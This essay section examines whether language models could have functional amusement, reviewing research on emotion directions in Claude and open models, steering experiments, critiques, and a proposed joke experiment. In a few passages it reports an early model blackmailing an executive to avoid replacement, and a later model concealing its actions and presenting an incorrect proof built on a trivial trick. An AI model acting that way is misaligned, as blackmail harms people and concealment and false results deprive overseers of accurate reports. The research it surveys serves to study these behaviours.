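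A low score is poor evidence against amusement, since a baby laughing at peekaboo would fail every test in this section. A model's odd taste doesn't show that nothing amuses it either, because people with very different tastes are all amused by something. The spoiled puns are stronger evidence, because a model that treats them like real puns is not responding to what makes real puns work. But this casts doubt specifically on the model's judgement of puns, and stronger models may no longer make the mistake.

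Ritchie noted in 2009 that researchers had concentrated on the structure of jokes and had not modelled their effects on the recipient's thoughts and emotions. Most newer tests still grade a model's answer about a joke and don't measure the joke's effect on the model. In a better experiment, based on Ding's method, a researcher could give a model either a working pun or the same pun with one word changed to spoil it, then an unrelated task, and compare how the model does the task in each case. If the working pun only made the model write more puns, that would resemble the lingering effect of the deer. A lasting disruption of the unrelated task would be better evidence of functional amusement than any joke score.

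## Emotion representations inside language models

Researchers can look for amusement more directly than by watching how a joke affects a later task, because they can record every number a model computes as it reads. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, for 171 emotion concepts, including "amused" and "playful". This work led Goldenberg and Gross to object to the label "functional emotions".

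### How to find an emotion in a list of numbers

At each of its layers, a language model computes an internal state for each word or fragment of a word. This state is a list of several thousand numbers, which specifies a point in a space with as many dimensions. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the direction in which these points move when a text involves a particular emotion.

They had Claude write short stories on 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. It wrote 12 stories for every combination of topic and emotion, or 1,200 per emotion. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it. The researchers then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal states from the 50th word fragment onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion they averaged these states and subtracted the average for all the emotions:

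Direction for "amused" = average state in amused stories − average state in all the stories

Finally, they removed from each direction the main patterns that also appeared in emotionless dialogues, since those patterns probably had nothing to do with emotion.

Suppose a state had only two numbers and there were only three emotions. If the average states were (7, 6) for amused stories, (3, 1) for sad ones and (2, −1) for frightened ones, the overall average would be (4, 2). The direction for "amused" would be (7, 6) − (4, 2) = (3, 4). The further a new state lies along that direction, the more active the amused representation is.

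The directions respond to more than emotional words. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a message from a user who has taken Tylenol and asks for advice. When the researchers changed only the dose, from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active.

### Steering

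Researchers test whether a direction affects what the model does by adding it to the model's internal states while the model is running, which they call *steering*. Sofroniew and colleagues express its strength as a fraction of the average length of a state. In the two-number example, if states have an average length of 10, steering towards "amused" at strength 0.5 means adding a step of length 5. The direction (3, 4) already has that length, so a state of (8, 1) would become (11, 5).

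Steering changes what the model writes. The unsteered model described an unspecified man as frustrated and defeated when asked how he felt, but called him "absolutely elated and joyful" when the "happy" direction was added.

The researchers also tested whether emotion directions affect the model's choices. They listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping somebody defraud elderly people, and had the model choose between each pair, presented in both orders. They used the 4,032 answers to calculate an Elo score, the rating used for chess players, for each activity. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping with the fraud scored 583.

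Activities tended to get higher preference scores when the "blissful" direction was more active as the model read about them (a correlation of 0.71), and lower scores when the "hostile" direction was more active (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model by adding a direction while it read half of the activities, leaving the other half unsteered. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, while adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 directions they tested, those that correlated more strongly with preference also shifted it more when added (a correlation of 0.85).

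So the directions do affect the model's choices, though perhaps not in the way that liking something affects a person's. When the researchers steered the model towards "blissful" at strength 0.3 and asked it to describe the fraud, it called defrauding the elderly "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength they used in the preference experiment, it didn't mention fraud and wrote about brightening someone's day instead. Part of the 212 points may therefore come from the model losing track of what it was choosing. This doesn't explain the correlation of 0.71, which the researchers measured without steering.

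None of the 64 activities involved hearing a joke. The closest were being surprised by something unexpected, which had a high score of 2,317, and engaging with a paradox that cannot be resolved, which scored 2,238. A preference for surprise and incongruity could be the beginning of a sense of humour, but a model trained to be a curious assistant would probably choose both activities anyway.

Weaker steering also changed the model's behaviour. In one test, an early version of the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered an executive's affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Steering it towards "desperate" at strength 0.05 raised this to 72 per cent, and steering it towards "calm" at the same strength lowered it to zero.

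### Whose emotion, and for how long

The same directions are active when the model reads about a desperate character in a novel or a message from a desperate user, so their activity doesn't by itself show that the assistant was desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the directions mostly represent whichever emotion matters for the words the model is processing or about to write, whoever has it.

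In one experiment, researchers wrote messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would express, such as a message from a user excited about putting their entire savings into a cryptocurrency. The emotion representations active at the end of the user's message were barely correlated with those active just before the reply (0.11). In another experiment, the model read about two people with different emotions. When the text later referred to one of them again, the representation of that person's emotion became active again, while the other's stayed low.

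The researchers also looked for a lasting record of a speaker's mood by training a classifier to detect a character's emotion while the character talked about something else. The classifier did well on dialogues like those in its training set, but the passages it responded to most in ordinary documents had little emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the training dialogues.

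People who get terrible news stay sad while they read something cheerful. A language model can instead use the earlier text whenever the sadness becomes relevant, so it may act consistently sad without a continuous state of sadness. The researchers suggest that it may be wrong to expect persistence from such a system, but they also say their methods could have missed a lasting state.

This matters less for amusement than for grief, because amusement at a pun is usually over in seconds. A bigger problem is that the directions aren't tied to any particular person or character. If the "amused" direction became active at a punchline, it might represent the amusement of the person telling the joke, of a character in it, or of the assistant about to reply. Anthropic's researchers found no separate set of emotion representations for the assistant. In this respect the model differs from the method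 actor Anthropic compares it to, who has to understand what a character thinks and feels to play the part well but also has emotions of their own.

### What the paper reports about amusement

In the appendix, the researchers sorted the 171 directions into ten groups by similarity. "Amused" and "playful" formed the smallest group, which Claude named "Playful Amusement". "Exuberant Joy" was a separate group of 20 emotions, and "surprised" was in a group of 41 called "Fear and Overwhelm". This fits Mobley's view that amusement differs from other pleasures, and it suggests that the model distinguishes amusement from surprise. But the researchers chose the number of groups, and amusement might have been grouped with joy if they had chosen a different number.

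Each direction also makes some words more likely and others less likely. "Amusing" was among the five words that the "calm" direction promoted most and the five that the "desperate" direction suppressed most. We would expect this if people can be amused only when they don't feel seriously threatened, but it may just reflect which words appear together in books.

Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, lowered the cosine similarity between the model's internal state and the directions for "playful" and "amused". Cosine similarity is 1 when a state points exactly along a direction and 0 when it is unrelated to it. "Playful" fell by 0.0279, the second-largest fall of all 171 emotions after "spiteful", and "amused" fell by 0.0242. The researchers measured these changes just before the model replied to neutral questions and to difficult messages, such as a question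 about how it felt about being retired. The falls suggest that training made the assistant less inclined to be playful in such conversations, but they don't suggest that jokes amuse it less.

The most suggestive example the researchers reported is one of surprise. A user asked the model to review an attached contract, but there was no attachment. "Surprised" became strongly active at the point in the model's reasoning where it mentioned the missing file. If the model had taken the attachment for granted, this comes close to meeting Hurley and colleagues' conditions for amusement, since the assumption turned out to be false and did no harm. Many office workers have found the same mistake mildly funny. The paper doesn't report whether "amused" also became active, or describe any experiment with jokes.

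### Other models

Researchers outside Anthropic have looked for the same structure in models that anyone can download. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude. The main dimension along which the model's emotion directions differed correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72, compared with 0.81 for Claude. The second dimension matched ratings of arousal, or how agitated an emotion is, but only in later layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

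van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found the pleasantness dimension in two smaller models, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. Arousal depended on which model had written the stories. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports both dimensions in three more open models. The pleasantness dimension is therefore not peculiar to Claude.

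But a model may need very little to have this structure. Hollowell found much of it in Gemma's starting representations of single words, before the model had processed any context. The arrangement of the directions is therefore weak evidence of anything like emotion, and the steering experiments matter more. The replications on Gemma and the two smaller models did not include steering, though *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) steers open models with a direction for pleasantness in general.

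The separate group for amusement may not be robust either. None of Hollowell's ten groups has a name that refers to amusement, and about a third of the emotions changed groups when the sorting procedure started from a different random point. In Gemma, "playful" was at the agitated end of the arousal dimension with "outraged" and "indignant".

### Concepts of emotion, or emotions

Goldenberg and Gross think Sofroniew and colleagues found concepts of emotions in the model rather than emotions. They make an argument about each of their two requirements, flexible interpretation and reorganised processing.

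They accept that the model detects emotional significance in flexible ways. But they say that a single, consistent direction for fear looks more like a learned concept, because brain activity in human fear varies between people and between occasions. This argument is weak because averaging 1,200 stories will give a single direction however much the individual states vary, just as averaging the brain scans of many frightened people would give a single picture of fear.

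Goldenberg and Gross's argument about reorganisation is better. In a person, fear changes attention and decisions for longer than a reflex lasts but not as long as a mood. They point out that Claude runs the same fixed sequence of computations whatever emotion is active, and they think the emotion directions influence its output just as any other feature of the context does. *Functional Emotion Without Character* similarly concludes that steering has shown that these representations have effects, but has not yet shown the coordinated changes in attention, memory and readiness to act that are typical of emotion.

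A fixed sequence of computations doesn't rule out such changes. How much a model draws on each earlier word depends on its current state, so an active emotion could in principle narrow its attention. A model that reasons in writing can also deliberate for longer or shorter. Some of the steering results look a little like reorganisation. With the "calm" direction subtracted, the model kept interrupting itself with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Strong steering towards "angry" seemed to disrupt its planning, and the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to blackmail the executive with. But the researchers measured what the model wrote and didn't measure its attention, so Goldenberg and Gross are right that the evidence they want is missing.

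They don't consider a brain necessary for emotion. They give the example of a group facing a common threat. The group's collective attention narrows and its decisions speed up, although the fear is spread across many people. They would be ready to say that a language model had emotions if its emotion representations caused a similar lasting reorganisation.

In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust is more sympathetic to Anthropic's usage. She compares "emotion" with "memory", which we apply to laptops without supposing that they experience remembering anything. The comparison shows that a functional use of the word need not be misleading. But a laptop's memory does the main job of memory, storing information and retrieving it later, whereas Goldenberg and Gross doubt that Claude's representations do the main job of emotion.

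### Emotions or situations

Another objection is that the directions may not represent emotions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that a model represents the kind of situation it is in, such as one where an agent is running out of options. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction extracted from stories about desperate people would partly match the situation, and steering with it would work to some extent. But the situation would drive the model's behaviour, rather than an emotion.

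Peiris draws mainly on Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. Its "desperate" representation became more active as it struggled and less active when it settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" representations became more active as it presented the incorrect proof. Peiris thinks satisfaction is out of place because the model had achieved nothing, whereas its situation had become that of someone presenting finished work. But people are often satisfied with wrong answers, so this example doesn't favour either view.

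A better example from Peiris is that steering the model towards either "paranoid", an emotion, or "perfectionist", a character trait, made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. The two have little in common emotionally, but both suit a situation that calls for care. In the same report, the emotion directions active on tasks that models preferred correlated more consistently with arousal (0.35 to 0.43) than with pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22). The preferred tasks may simply have been more engaging.

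Peiris proposes deciding between the views by examining episodes in which the model hid what it had done. Anthropic had analysed these episodes with *sparse autoencoders*, programs that break a model's activity into recurring patterns without starting from a list of emotions. Anthropic found patterns connected with concealment and avoiding suspicion. If activity along the emotion directions doesn't change while these patterns are active, something other than the emotions is probably causing the behaviour.

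The two hypotheses may be closer than Peiris suggests. Appraisal is a judgement about a situation, and "I am running out of options" is much of what a desperate person thinks. The hypotheses are easier to separate for amusement. The "amused" direction could represent only that somebody is telling a joke and that laughter usually comes next, and a model could represent that even if the joke wasn't funny.

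### A test with jokes

An experiment on amusement should test whether the "amused" direction activates at a punchline, whether it weakens when the joke is repeated, and whether it changes what the model does next.

A researcher could study the punchline with four versions of the joke about Uncle William, made by pairing each of two openings with each of two replies. Someone says that William has a new cedar chest or a new wheelchair, and a friend replies that William only had a wooden leg or a wooden table the last time they met.

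| First remark | Reply ends with "leg" | Reply ends with "table" |
|---|---|---|
| A new cedar chest | The joke | An ordinary remark about furniture |
| A new wheelchair | An ordinary remark about his health | A clash with no second meaning |

If the direction responds only to wooden legs, both versions that end with "leg" should activate it equally. If it responds to any incongruity, the wheelchair and table versions should activate it as much as the joke does. It is more likely to represent amusement if the joke activates it more than any of the three alternatives does.

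Every version should continue with the same dull sentence, such as "Then they went in to lunch", and the researcher should compare the model's states across that whole sentence. Looking for one peak at the word "leg" would be a mistake, because Hollowell found that at least 52 per cent of Gemma's emotion directions were most active on word fragments that express no concept. Nobody in the text should laugh, because the "amused" direction comes from stories about amused characters and may respond to descriptions of chuckling. The experiment would need many jokes, which people should rate for funniness. A formula can't yet replace the raters, because *Jokes Aside* (2026) tried four measures of incongruity based on the distances between word meanings and found no correlation with humour ratings.

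To test the situation hypothesis, the researcher could add spoiled puns and announce each one as a joke. A direction that represents joke-telling should be as active for these as for working puns, while one that represents amusement should be less active. A model might misclassify a spoiled pun as a real one, as GPT-4o often did, so the researcher should ask it to explain each pun and exclude any whose explanation is wrong.

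The effect of repetition is harder to interpret. A language model predicts a text much better the second time it appears in a conversation, so almost any response to surprise will weaken. Its training data also includes descriptions of people groaning at old jokes, so it may represent boredom because a listener would be bored. The researcher should therefore repeat some startling facts as often as the jokes and check whether "amused" falls faster for the jokes than "surprised" does for the facts. Jokes about other people's blunders should lose less of their effect than puns, as they did for Hollingworth's volunteers. All the jokes would have to be new, because a famous one may appear thousands of times in the training data.

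The effect on later processing matters most to Goldenberg and Gross. As in the experiment based on Ding's method, an unrelated task could follow each version. The researcher should record how long the model reasons, which parts of the task it attends to and how often it checks its assumptions. If the joke makes a difference, the researcher could run the test again and remove the "amused" direction from the model's states during the punchline. With *h* for a state and *v* for the direction, scaled to a length of 1, the formula is:

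New state = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

If removing the representation of amusement eliminates the later effect, and removing a random direction doesn't, the representation was probably responsible. If the effect is that the model checks its assumptions more carefully, it would resemble the effect of the reward that Hurley and colleagues describe.

The researcher could also add the direction when there is no joke and ask the model what is funny. This would resemble Itzhak Fried's stimulation of a patient's brain, during which the patient said a picture of a horse was funny. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with other emotions and asked what had just happened, it usually replied that it had no context, and it didn't invent an event to match the emotion. A model steered towards "amused" might do the same, or it might start to find the question funny.

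Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Researchers outside the AI companies could run it, because Hollowell has released the code and data for finding all 171 directions in Gemma, including "amused". The experiment would not show whether the model felt anything.
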